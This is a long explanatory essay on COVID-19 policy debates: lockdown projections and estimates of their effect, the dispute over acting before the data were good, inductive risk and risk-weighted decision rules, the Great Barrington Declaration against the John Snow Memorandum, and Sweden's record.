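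The case for moralisation is that precautions mainly protect other people, so self-interested people take too few of them. Suppose that wearing a mask has a benefit of 4 to the wearer and 9 to others, and causes the wearer discomfort of 10. The total benefit of 13 exceeds the discomfort, but a selfish person will not wear one. If guilt or a neighbour's disapproval makes going without a mask feel worse by 7, that person will wear one without police or fines. Belle and Cantarelli mention a Danish survey in which people who wanted to minimise deaths, whatever else had to be given up, were also more willing to keep their distance. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if moral conviction made people more cooperative.

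The same disapproval can enforce a precaution that does more harm than good. If a precaution has a benefit of 3.5 for the person who takes it and 0.5 for others, but imposes a burden of 10, people will still take it to avoid disapproval worth 7, since 3.5 plus 7 is more than 10. Whether moral pressure helps therefore depends on whether the precaution works, and the pressure makes that harder to discuss.

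### How far to trust hypothetical choices

The choices in these experiments were hypothetical, and Filippin and Mantovani warn that people may give lives more weight in a survey than they would in reality, perhaps because it feels like the decent answer. They therefore advise against treating the exact trade-off rates as meaningful. They are somewhat reassured that participants responded consistently to how much had to be given up to save a life, which participants would not have done if they had only wanted to look good.

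Chorus and colleagues tried to make the choices feel real by telling people, truthfully, that senior policymakers would see the results. They also cite a Swiss study in which a choice experiment on immigration policy was a fairly reliable guide to how people voted in an actual referendum. Alsan and colleagues found that people whose worry had increased were more willing to download a contact-tracing app, so survey answers had some connection with behaviour.

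Preferences may also change as an epidemic goes on. The Dutch survey took place on a single day, when the national argument about easing the lockdown was at its height. Chorus and colleagues expected the weights to shift once the economic damage became more visible.

The packages also presented their outcomes as certain. In April 2020 the Dutch government did not know whether easing the lockdown would lead to 8,000 or 18,500 more deaths, and someone who would accept 8,000 might refuse to risk 18,500.

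## Uncertain forecasts and how cautious to be

In March 2020, governments had to rely on rough forecasts. Two people could accept the same epidemic model and still expect different things to happen, because a model's results hold only if its assumptions do. They could also agree about what was likely but disagree about how much to give up to avoid the worst outcome.

### What Report 9 projected

*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9, simulated the epidemic in Britain and the United States. Imperial College London published it on 16 March 2020, a week before the British lockdown.

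Ferguson and colleagues used census and other data to simulate a population in which people belonged to households, schools and workplaces. An infected person could pass on the virus in any of these places or in the wider community. The researchers estimated from the early spread in Wuhan that each case would infect an average of 2.4 other people while nobody was immune (the basic reproduction number, or R0). They also estimated an infection fatality rate of 0.9% from Chinese data, adjusted for the ages of the British population.

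They calculated that if nobody did anything to avoid infection, 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. As a rough check of the British figure, 81% of 65 million people is about 53 million infections, and 0.9% of those is about 470,000 deaths.

Both inputs, R0 and the fatality rate, were uncertain. The simulated British death toll was 410,000 with an R0 of 2.0 and 550,000 with an R0 of 2.6. The fatality rate mattered more, because its plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4% would mean anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths for the same number of infections.

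Ferguson and colleagues then compared two strategies. Mitigation meant slowing the epidemic by isolating cases, quarantining their households and having people over 70 keep their distance. It would halve the deaths, but at the peak Britain would still need eight times as many critical care beds as it could provide. Suppression meant shrinking the epidemic by getting each case to infect fewer than one other person on average. The whole population would have to keep its distance at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, perhaps in 18 months or more. With all the measures they considered in use, simulated deaths over two years fell to between 8,700 and 39,000, depending on how early the government reacted to new outbreaks.

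"Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand" concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", but it did not consider the ethical or economic implications of suppression or mitigation. "Viable" meant mainly that hospitals could cope, so someone who thought 18 months of distancing was worse than a few weeks of collapsed health services could accept every number in the paper and still reject its conclusion.

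### Reading a projection as a prediction

A person who accepts Report 9 accepts that about 510,000 people will die if the inputs are right and nobody changes their behaviour. They need not expect 510,000 deaths, because Ferguson and colleagues thought people would very probably become more careful without any order. *What's Missing in Pandemic Models*, a philosopher's essay in Nautilus, distinguishes forecasting the future from projecting several hypothetical futures, and the 510,000 deaths were a projection.

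Disease modellers struggled throughout 2020 against misunderstanding and misuse of their work, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021). The wording of Report 9 made it easier to misread. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they "would predict" 510,000 deaths, put the word "unlikely" in brackets, and labelled the scenario "Do nothing" in their tables. That label suggests a government that does nothing, but the scenario also assumes that 65 million people don't change their behaviour as deaths mount. A minister who wanted to know what would happen without a lockdown could easily have taken the figure as the answer.

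Britain had about 60,000 excess deaths in the first wave. This toll neither confirms nor refutes the projection of 510,000, which assumed that Britain would take no action, though someone who read it as a forecast would conclude that it was more than eight times too high. The scenarios closer to what Britain did gave between 8,700 and 98,000 deaths over two years. The first wave alone fell within that range and another deadly wave followed in the winter, so these projections were, if anything, too low.

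A better criticism of Report 9 is that its "Do nothing" scenario is a poor baseline for judging a lockdown. Subtracting the actual deaths from the scenario's 510,000 credits the lockdown with lives saved by precautions that frightened people took on their own.

### How many deaths lockdowns prevented

The number of deaths a lockdown prevents depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose an epidemic would kill 500,000 people if nobody reacted, 200,000 if people took their own precautions, and 60,000 under a lockdown. The lockdown would prevent 140,000 deaths, not 440,000.

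Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, used recorded deaths in 11 countries to estimate how many people each case had infected at each stage of the epidemic. They estimated that this number fell from an average of 3.8 to 0.66 by 4 May 2020, and attributed an 81% reduction in transmission to lockdowns. They then calculated how many people would have died if transmission had stayed at its starting level, and concluded that government measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths.

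In the model used by Flaxman and colleagues, transmission could change only on the dates when governments introduced measures. Suppose each case infects three others until frightened people cut the number to 1.5 in the days before a lockdown, and the lockdown then halves it to 0.75. A model of this kind will estimate that government measures cut transmission by 75%, although the lockdown cut it by only 50%. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that they had ignored voluntary changes in behaviour and had therefore overestimated how many people would have died without intervention. They also noted an error in the other direction, because they had not allowed for extra deaths in overwhelmed hospitals.

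Other researchers took a model the Imperial team had built for American states and applied it to Europe. In their analysis, lockdown appeared to have little or no effect, because transmission had already fallen a long way before it began. The estimate of 81% therefore depends heavily on the choice of model.

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to measure voluntary caution directly, using mobile phone records of customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the middle of April. A simple comparison suggested that stay-at-home orders had cut visits by about half, but the orders came at the same time as the fear, so this comparison could not separate their effects.

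Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same commuting area on opposite sides of a boundary. The Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island, for example, were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, were not. Visits fell sharply on both sides, and the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall. People also avoided the busiest shops most and stayed away more where there had been more local deaths, as one would expect if they feared infection. When governments lifted orders, visits recovered by only about 5%.

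*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* provides strong evidence about shopping but weaker evidence about deaths. Its phone records of shop visits don't capture private parties. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* also points out that people may treat an order as a sign that the outbreak is serious. If the Illinois order alarmed people in Iowa, comparing the two neighbouring states would miss that part of its effect.

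A small change in behaviour can also have a large effect on deaths. If each case infects 1.1 others, 1,000 new infections become about 2,600 after ten rounds of transmission, or about two months. If each case infects 0.9 others, they become about 350. An order that cuts transmission by less than a fifth can therefore leave about a seventh as many people catching the virus two months later. Syverson himself sees a case for restrictions, arguing in Chicago Booth that people choosing their own precautions take too little account of those they might infect.

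Epidemiologists can build fear into their models. In the New York model described in *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the strength of people's voluntary reaction is

1 − e^(−φD)

where D is the number of deaths reported the day before and φ measures how strongly people respond to them. If φ is 0.005, the reaction is 39% of its maximum when 100 people die in a day and 92% when 500 do. Deaths then slow their own growth, and the total stays below a "Do nothing" projection. But someone has to choose φ, and a modeller who chooses a high value will find that lockdowns add little.

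Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024), in *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, excluded studies that relied on forecasts of an uncontrolled epidemic, including those of Ferguson and Flaxman. From nearly 20,000 studies, they kept 22 that compared changes in mortality between places with stricter and looser rules and could be converted to a common measure. They estimated that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2% or 10.7%, depending on the method, which amounts to between 6,000 and 23,000 deaths prevented in Europe.

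The 3.2% figure is relative to governments that only gave advice, so it measures what compulsion added where people had already been warned and advised to stay at home. Herby and colleagues accept that some compulsory measures may have been needed to prompt voluntary caution in the first place. Their method could not detect this effect because almost every country imposed some compulsory measure.

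The estimates behind the 3.2% average also varied widely, with the eight studies ranging from 35% fewer deaths to 12% more. Herby and colleagues weighted each study by its statistical precision, which gave two of the eight 58% of the weight, but a precise estimate can still be biased. A simple average gives 8.9%. *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19* (2022), an earlier version, gave a figure of 0.2%.

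| | Flaxman and colleagues | Goolsbee and Syverson | Herby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed alternative to the measures | Transmission stays at its starting level. | People behave like their neighbours across the boundary. | Governments give advice only. |
| Outcome | Deaths, estimated with a model | Visits to businesses | Deaths, compared between places |
| Result | 3.1 million deaths averted in 11 countries | 7 points of a 60-point fall | 3.2% to 10.7% fewer deaths |

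Flaxman and colleagues' estimate is more than a hundred times as large as the top of Herby and colleagues' range for Europe, mostly because the two use different comparisons. Flaxman and colleagues include the effect of everything people and governments did, while Herby and colleagues include only what compulsion added to advice. A cabinet choosing between strong advice and a lockdown needed the second kind of estimate, but for its own country at the time of the decision.

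An average may also mislead because a lockdown's effect depends on its timing. If cases double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by five. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimated that locking down one week earlier would have led to 23,000 fewer deaths, but Herby and colleagues deliberately left out studies that looked only at timing. An early lockdown could have saved many lives even if the average lockdown saved few.

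Other estimates lie between the extremes. Two American studies cited in *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* found 30% fewer new cases one week after counties imposed lockdowns and 37% fewer after 15 days, though these are cases, not deaths. According to a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy, and Public Health*, 300,000 American deaths could have been averted before vaccines. The philosophers O'Connor and Weatherall write that "the jury is still out" on whether stay-at-home orders were effective and worthwhile, which seems fair.

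If people would have been cautious anyway, a lockdown does less harm as well as less good. For example, if customers would have avoided restaurants without a lockdown, the lockdown didn't cause most of the restaurants' losses. It is therefore inconsistent to estimate that a lockdown saved few lives because people would have been cautious anyway, and then blame it for the whole fall in national income. School closures are different, because most children would probably have gone to school if schools had stayed open.

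More data will narrow some of these disagreements, but they will persist even after the outcome is known. Mills (2021), in *Unmasking Scientific Expertise*, recalls that in 1976 the American government began vaccinating the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. People still disagree about whether that was a sensible precaution. As Mills argues, judging a policy afterwards takes essentially the same reasoning as deciding on it beforehand.

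### Acting before the data were good

In March 2020 the American news site STAT published two essays by epidemiologists who agreed that the data on Covid-19 were poor but disagreed about what to conclude from that. Ioannidis (2020), in *A fiasco in the making?*, called the response a possible "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco". Nobody knew how many people had caught the virus, so its fatality rate was also unknown. He calculated that if 1% of Americans caught it and 0.3% of those died, there would be about 10,000 deaths. He also described a pessimistic scenario, which he did not endorse, in which the virus killed more than 40 million people worldwide.

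He was just as worried about lockdowns, which would have unknown consequences if they lasted months or years. He thought billions of lives might eventually be at stake. In closing lines reprinted by MedicalBrief, he wrote, "If we decide to jump off the cliff, we need some data".

Lipsitch (2020) replied the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*. He agreed that the United States had tested too few people and that the risk of dying from infection remained uncertain. But people could tell that hospitals were in danger without knowing separately how many people were infected and what share of infections were severe. The number of severe cases is the product of the two, and doctors in country after country could see it growing.

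Lipsitch's argument is good because two explanations of the same number of hospital patients can imply the same short-term danger. A ward with 1,000 patients may reflect 20,000 infections with a 5% chance of hospital treatment or 100,000 with a 1% chance. If the epidemic doubles every three days, there will be 2,000 patients three days later in both cases. Growth could not continue as long in the second case, because fewer people would be left to infect. Ioannidis was right that this difference mattered for a policy lasting many months.

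Waiting for better data also let the epidemic grow. If cases double every three days, they multiply about 25 times in two weeks, so a government that took two weeks to survey antibodies would learn the fatality rate but face a far larger epidemic. Ioannidis could answer that a lockdown might be politically hard to end once started, so acting early could also limit a government's later options.

In "Models v. Evidence", a May 2020 essay in Boston Review, the philosopher Jonathan Fuller traced the dispute to two traditions in epidemiology. Epidemiologists who work with public health agencies draw on many kinds of data and use models to anticipate an outbreak. Clinical epidemiologists, who study treatments, trust randomised trials most and have learned to be sceptical because so many plausible treatments turned out not to work. Fuller called the two traditions "competing philosophies of scientific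 knowledge" (quoted in The Living Library).

Fuller wanted to combine the two camps' approaches. The American Council on Science and Health quotes his advice that scientists should be "acting with one hand while collecting more information with the other". Lipsitch replied that Fuller had misidentified what divided the camps. He thought they disagreed mainly about when to act, since any good scientist would welcome every relevant kind of evidence. Ioannidis, who also replied, wanted policymakers to take the harms of pandemic policies as seriously as their benefits.

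The habits people learn in each field seem to matter. A clinical researcher who doubts a new drug leaves the patient on the existing treatment, which is usually tolerable. Holding off on restrictions during an outbreak because of doubts about them leaves the epidemic growing. People trained in the two fields may therefore place the burden of proof differently without noticing. The disagreement could also become personal. Naked Capitalism's *Are Evidence-Based Medicine and Public Health Incompatible?* (2024) describes a video call with the British prime minister that included the modeller Angela McLean and Carl Heneghan, who directed Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. McLean referred to Heneghan as "this fuckwitt" in a private message.

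### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. He thought that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he would demand far stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel.

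Suppose two advisers agree that an epidemic has a 20% chance of overwhelming the hospitals, and that failing to act would in that case cause 200 units of harm. The first thinks that unnecessary action would cause 40 units. On her figures, acting is better if 200 times the probability that the hospitals are overwhelmed exceeds 40 times the probability that they cope, which is true whenever the chance of their being overwhelmed is above one in six. She recommends acting. The second thinks that unnecessary action would cause 100 units, which raises the threshold to one in three, so he recommends waiting. If each reported only "the threat is real" or "the threat is unproven", a minister would think that they disagreed about the epidemic.

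Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. The same batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for a monkey but not for a child, so a single verdict that "the vaccine is safe" could not serve both the vet and the doctor. In the example, both advisers would report 20%, and the minister would weigh the two mistakes himself.

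Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who gives a probability of 20% has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 20%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. He seems right, but his answer doesn't explain how the scientist arrived at 20%.

Heather Douglas took up that problem in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. A pathologist who wrongly counts a doubtful growth as cancer will overstate the danger, and one who wrongly leaves it out will understate it. These judgements affect the data that are later used to calculate probabilities.

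Report 9 contains similar judgements, and describes its assumptions about the effect of each measure as "largely conservative (i.e. pessimistic)". Pessimism about mild measures makes strict ones look necessary. Erring that way is sensible for someone who most fears an uncontrolled epidemic, but someone who most feared a needless lockdown would have called the opposite assumptions conservative.

In Douglas's account, values may affect how much evidence a scientist requires, but they are not evidence themselves. For example, a scientist may demand more proof before endorsing a school closure because closures harm children, but wanting schools open is not a reason to conclude that they spread the virus less.

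Douglas is right that nobody can remove every such judgement, but Jeffrey's advice is still the better working rule, because hidden caution tends to accumulate. Suppose projected deaths are the product of three inputs, and a modeller raises each by 25% to be safe. The projection is then nearly double her real estimate. A minister who mistakes this for her best guess and doubles it for safety will plan for almost four times as many deaths as the modeller expects.

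### The same probabilities and different verdicts

Suppose Ines and Karl agree that, without a certain measure, an epidemic will kill 10,000 people with probability 0.6, 50,000 with probability 0.3 and 500,000 with probability 0.1. They also agree that the measure would halve the deaths, and that its costs, including lost liberty and income, are as bad as 40,000 deaths.

| Epidemic | Probability | Loss without the measure | Loss with the measure |
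|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.6 | 10,000 | 5,000 + 40,000 = 45,000 |
| Serious | 0.3 | 50,000 | 25,000 + 40,000 = 65,000 |
| Catastrophic | 0.1 | 500,000 | 250,000 + 40,000 = 290,000 |
| Expected loss | | 71,000 | 75,500 |

Karl compares the expected losses, multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results. Doing nothing has the lower expected loss, by 4,500. Someone who looked only at the worst case would choose the measure, because the worst loss is 290,000 with it and 500,000 without it. But that rule ignores the probabilities, so it would favor the measure even if the catastrophe had one chance in a million.

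The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule between these two in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). A person using it starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected loss. Ines uses r(p) = p², so she gives a 90% chance of an improvement a weight of 0.81 and a 60% chance a weight of 0.36.

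Without the measure, Ines calculates as follows.

1. The worst outcome is a loss of 500,000.
2. There is a 0.9 chance of doing at least 450,000 better than that. The weight is 0.81, so she subtracts 364,500, which leaves 135,500.
3. There is a 0.6 chance of doing a further 40,000 better. The weight is 0.36, so she subtracts 14,400, which leaves 121,100.

With the measure, Ines starts from 290,000. The next outcome is 225,000 better, so she subtracts 0.81 × 225,000, or 182,250. The best outcome is another 20,000 better, so she subtracts 0.36 × 20,000, or 7,200. The result is 100,550, which is less than 121,100, so she chooses the measure.

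Ines and Karl both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. Ines gives less weight than Karl does to the chance that things will turn out well, because she cares more about how bad the worst outcomes are. More evidence about the probabilities would change her verdict only if it changed her estimates.

The choice in this example is close, as it is in many real decisions. The measure halves the loss and adds 40,000, so it is worth taking whenever the loss without it, by the person's own rule, exceeds 80,000. Ines would still choose the measure if she were much less cautious, for example with r(p) = p^1.2. Karl would also choose it if he raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 12% and reduced the other chances in proportion. Either a small difference in belief or a small difference in caution can therefore produce the same argument about a lockdown, and the two people may not know which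 difference is causing it.

Many decision theorists think Ines is making a mistake. On the standard theory, a rational person weights outcomes by their probabilities, and any caution should show up in how bad she thinks each outcome is. For instance, she might judge a catastrophe that kills 500,000 to be more than ten times as bad as an epidemic that kills 50,000, because society would break down. Buchak replies that a person may reasonably care about how the possible outcomes are spread, including how bad the worst could be, as well as about each outcome separately.

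Governments face many threats, which is a strong argument for Karl's position. If a government faced 100 independent threats like this one, refusing the measure each time would lead to about 7.1 million deaths on average, while adopting it each time would do harm equivalent to 7.55 million deaths, leaving the country worse off by the equivalent of 450,000 deaths. The argument is weaker for a pandemic, which may come once in a lifetime, because the losses from a catastrophe cannot average out over epidemics that never happen.

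### Precaution against the virus and against the remedy

The precautionary principle has milder and stronger forms. The mild form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration at the United Nations' 1992 environmental summit, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious damage. Lipsitch's argument relies only on this mild form, and Ioannidis could accept it too, because it leaves open whether a lockdown is cost-effective.

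Stronger forms of the precautionary principle require people to prevent a possible catastrophe even when its probability is unknown and prevention is expensive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a principle forbids every option, because inaction and precaution can both end in disaster. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower version that applies only when people have no reliable probabilities, some options could lead to an outcome they cannot accept, and they would lose little by choosing the option with the best worst case.

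In February 2020 the first two conditions arguably held. The third was harder for a lockdown to meet, because its harms were large and nobody had tried one on this scale. Ferguson and colleagues warned that no public health measure so disruptive had ever lasted so long, and that it was "not at all certain" that suppression would succeed in the long term.

The measure may also carry a small chance of very high costs. Suppose that in the example its average cost is still equivalent to 40,000 deaths, but there is now a 90% chance that it costs 10,000 and a 10% chance that it costs 310,000, perhaps because of a long depression. Suppose also that these chances don't depend on how the epidemic goes. The expected loss with the measure is still 75,500, but the worst case, a catastrophic epidemic and a depression together, is now a loss of 560,000. Ines's risk-weighted loss with the measure rises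 from 100,550 to about 123,000, which is more than the 121,100 for doing nothing. Doing nothing is now better by all three rules.

A cautious person therefore has to consider how bad the extreme outcomes could be for both the virus and unemployment. Using worst-case figures for one and average figures for the other biases the comparison.

How cautious to be also depends on whether people can undo their choice. Deaths are permanent, and although a government can lift a lockdown, some of its harms are also hard to reverse, such as a bankrupt business or a child who never returns to school. A short measure is easier to defend on these grounds than a long one, because it gives people time to learn more.

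In the original example, suppose a brief pause would do harm equivalent to 5,000 deaths but let the government learn which kind of epidemic was coming, and still adopt the full measure afterwards. It would then adopt the measure only if the epidemic was going to be catastrophic. The loss would be 15,000 in the mild case, 55,000 in the serious one and 295,000 in the catastrophic one. The expected loss would be 55,000 and Ines's risk-weighted loss 86,200, both lower than for either of the original options. Only a person who looked solely at the worst case would still prefer to start the full measure at once, because pausing would raise the worst-case loss by 5,000.

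So Ines and Karl would both choose the pause while still disagreeing about how cautious to be. The value of the pause depends on the government learning something during it and being willing to end it if the news is good.

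## The dispute between scientists over focused protection

In October 2020, two groups of scientists gave governments opposite advice about COVID-19. Both accepted that the disease was far more dangerous for the old than for the young and that restrictions were doing harm. Cases were rising again across Europe, and no large trial had yet shown whether a vaccine worked.

### The two documents

Harvard biostatistician Martin Kulldorff, Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta, and Stanford physician and health economist Jay Bhattacharya signed the *Great Barrington Declaration* on 4 October 2020. They argued that lockdowns were reducing childhood vaccination and cancer screening, worsening heart disease and damaging mental health. They expected these harms to cause more deaths in later years, with the working class and the young worst affected. They called keeping students out of school "a grave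 injustice".

Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya proposed that people at minimal risk of dying go back to normal life at once, with schools, restaurants and offices open. As these people caught the virus and became immune, the population would reach herd immunity, which the three scientists defined as the point at which the rate of new infections is stable. Meanwhile, society would shield the vulnerable, a policy the scientists called focused protection. Nursing homes would use staff who were already immune and would test other staff and all visitors often. Retired people at home would have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors. For households with several generations, the scientists wrote only that public health professionals could work out the measures.

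*Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Alwan, Burgess and colleagues, 2020), a letter with 31 authors, appeared in reply in *The Lancet* on 15 October. It set out what became known as the John Snow Memorandum, named after the doctor who traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854. Marc Lipsitch, who had argued in March for acting before the data were good, was one of the 31. Alwan, Burgess and colleagues called herd immunity through infection "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They argued that uncontrolled spread among the young would cause illness and death in the whole population and overwhelm hospitals, and that epidemics would keep coming back if immunity faded. They estimated that vulnerable people made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions, and thought that isolating so many people for long was practically impossible and highly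 unethical.

Alwan and colleagues wanted restrictions to continue in the short term, until infections were low enough for testing and contact tracing to contain each outbreak. They pointed to Japan, Vietnam and New Zealand, where life had returned almost to normal, and expected vaccines and treatments "within the coming months".

### What they agreed on and where they divided

Both groups wanted special protection for the vulnerable and worried about the poor, and neither wanted lockdowns to go on indefinitely. Alwan and colleagues accepted that lockdowns had substantially harmed mental and physical health and the economy. Pimenta, a former intensive care doctor who signed the Memorandum, called lockdowns a last resort.

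The two groups chose different figures to describe the danger. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya wrote that the risk of death was more than a thousand times higher for the old and infirm than for the young, while Alwan and colleagues wrote that the infection fatality rate was several times that of seasonal flu. Both statements were true. Their real differences are easier to see if we sort their premises into the five kinds used for the argument about the grandmother.

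| Kind of premise | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The vulnerable are the old and infirm, with no age given. | The vulnerable are all those at risk of severe illness, up to 30% of people in some regions. |
| Current fact | COVID-19 is less dangerous to children than influenza. | Infection can cause lasting illness even in young, healthy people. |
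| Forecast | Immunity will build up, and waiting for a vaccine will do irreparable damage. | Immunity may fade, and vaccines will arrive within months. |
| Causal claim | Society can protect the vulnerable while the virus spreads among everyone else. | No country can confine an uncontrolled outbreak to one part of society. |
| Value claim | It is unjust to place the heaviest burden on the young and the working class. | It is unethical to isolate large numbers of vulnerable people for a long time. |

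The definition of "vulnerable" matters more than it seems to. The thousandfold difference in risk was between children and the very old, but an infected 60-year-old was only about 17 times as likely to die as an infected 30-year-old. A plan for focused protection has to classify a 60-year-old bus driver as vulnerable or not. If he is, he needs an income while he stays at home. Otherwise, he faces a 1% chance of dying if he catches the virus.

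### How well the protection had to work

The causal claim was the most important one, as an invented but realistic example shows. Suppose a country has 60 million people, of whom 12 million are vulnerable and have a fatality rate of 4%, while the other 48 million have a rate of 0.1%. Each case infects 2.5 others while nobody is immune. Once 60% of people are immune, each case infects only one other person (2.5 × 0.4), so the epidemic stops growing. Reaching that point takes 36 million infections.

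If all 36 million infections are among people at low risk, 36,000 people die. Each 1% of the vulnerable who also catch the virus adds 4,800 deaths, so the total is 60,000 if 5% of them catch it and 156,000 if 25% do. Without any protection, 60% of both groups would catch it and about 317,000 people would die.

Now suppose the alternative is to keep restrictions until a vaccine arrives, and 15% of both groups catch the virus in the meantime. About 79,000 people die. Focused protection therefore saves lives only if fewer than 9% of the vulnerable become infected. People who would accept 50,000 more deaths to avoid those months of restrictions would still reject focused protection if they expected more than about 19% of the vulnerable to catch the virus. So two people with the same values could disagree about the plan because one expected 5% of the vulnerable to be infected and the other expected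 25%.

The comparison also depends on when a vaccine is expected. If it takes years, and 40% of both groups catch the virus before it arrives, about 211,000 people die under the restrictions. Focused protection then leads to fewer deaths if fewer than about 36% of the vulnerable become infected.

Keeping the figure below 9% would have been hard. If the 36 million infections took place over six months, about 3% of low-risk people would catch the virus each week. A care home with 40 staff would have about one newly infected worker every week, and would have to find each one before they infected residents. Using immune staff would have helped, but few were immune at the start.

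The limited evidence available at the time was discouraging. The British government had already advised its most vulnerable citizens to shield at home. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who advised the government, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this had not been very successful, according to openDemocracy (2023). He still favoured protecting the people who care for the vulnerable, which he called "cocooning", because many vulnerable people need care and cannot avoid all contact.

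British officials had a paper on the subject before the dispute began, *Segmentation and shielding of the most vulnerable members of the population* (2020), dated 31 May. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's panel of scientists, had access to it at its meeting on 6 August but didn't discuss it. Several witnesses later told the Inquiry that focused protection was unworkable. *The email that explains our Covid lockdown mistakes*, published by Collateral Global, a charity that studies the harm done by lockdowns, disputes this and argues that the government should have started such protection before the first wave. No country tried the full plan, so nobody knows what share of the vulnerable it would have kept safe.

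### Which forecasts events settled

Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November 2020, 36 days after the Great Barrington Declaration was signed, that their vaccine was more than 90% effective. Britain approved it on 2 December and began vaccinating that month. An old person who avoided infection during the winter could therefore be far better protected when exposed to the virus later. This was the most important forecast, and Alwan and colleagues got it right.

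Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya wrote that herd immunity did not depend on a vaccine and that waiting for one would do too much damage. They did not predict that there would be no vaccine. Mike Hulme, a human geographer at Cambridge who signed the Declaration, doubted that vaccines would eliminate the risk and thought that in any case they would come too late to prevent enormous harm to society. He was right that they would not eliminate the risk, since vaccinated people still caught the virus. His second claim was partly a forecast of when vaccines would arrive, and he was too pessimistic about that.

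According to *The COVID-19 pandemic*, the dispute would have become more important if the world had faced two or three more years without vaccines or better hospital treatment, but letting the virus spread soon lost its appeal once vaccines arrived. This is evidence that the dispute was not purely a clash of values, because news about a vaccine can't change how much a term of school is worth compared with a life.

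The dispute about immunity had a less clear outcome. A review of 65 studies, published in *The Lancet* in 2023, found that after 40 weeks past infection gave nearly 80% protection against reinfection with the earlier variants, but only about 36% against the first Omicron variant. Protection against severe illness remained close to 90%. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya were right that infection gives useful immunity. Alwan and colleagues, who had said it was "unclear how long" immunity would last, had little basis for expecting it to wane.

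However, the plan also depended on immunity among other people to shield the vulnerable once they came out of isolation. But Omicron spread through populations in which most people had been vaccinated, infected or both. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), which reprints part of the UK Inquiry's summary, gives an estimated 5 million people infected in Britain at the peak of that wave. More than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 there between November 2021 and June 2022. By then, old people were protected mostly by their own immunity, and vaccination was the safest way for them to get it.

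Some of the Memorandum's expectations also failed. It proposed short-term restrictions and better contact tracing as a way to prevent further lockdowns, but England locked down again in November 2020 and January 2021. It also called the evidence "very clear" that controlling the virus until vaccines came was the best policy. That judgment proved right, but it was more certain than the evidence allowed, because no large trial had yet shown that any vaccine worked.

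### Sweden's record

People on both sides cite Sweden, which relied mainly on advice and kept schools open for children up to about 16. But Sweden was not a test of the Declaration, because upper secondary schools and universities switched to distance learning, and from 29 March 2020 the government limited public gatherings to 50 people. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* traces the idea that Sweden wanted herd immunity to a Facebook post of 13 March 2020 by Annika Linde, a former state epidemiologist. She claimed that the public health agency meant to isolate the vulnerable while about 60% of people became infected. Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist at the time, denied it and said the aim was a slow spread that hospitals could handle.

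The government-appointed Swedish Corona Commission (2022) concluded that relying on voluntary measures had been "fundamentally correct" and had left people freer than in many other countries. It also concluded that the measures were too few and came too late, and that Sweden should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centres and other indoor meeting places in mid-March 2020.

The commission's finding damages the case for focused protection. The commission found that Swedish policy had rested on a belief that the authorities could protect older people while the virus circulated, and that this was "more of a hope than a plan". The virus got into many care homes, and some residents never saw a doctor. Supporters of the Declaration can reply, correctly, that Sweden failed to carry out the protection they had in mind. But Sweden is a rich country with a capable state, and if it could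 not manage this in a hurry, other countries had reason to doubt that they could.

The commission was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary. One reason was that many countries that had used them did significantly worse than Sweden. This is weak evidence, because governments facing the worst outbreaks were also the most likely to lock down. Its other reasons were a value judgement that only very extreme threats can justify removing so much freedom, and a forecast that people would not tolerate such measures for long.

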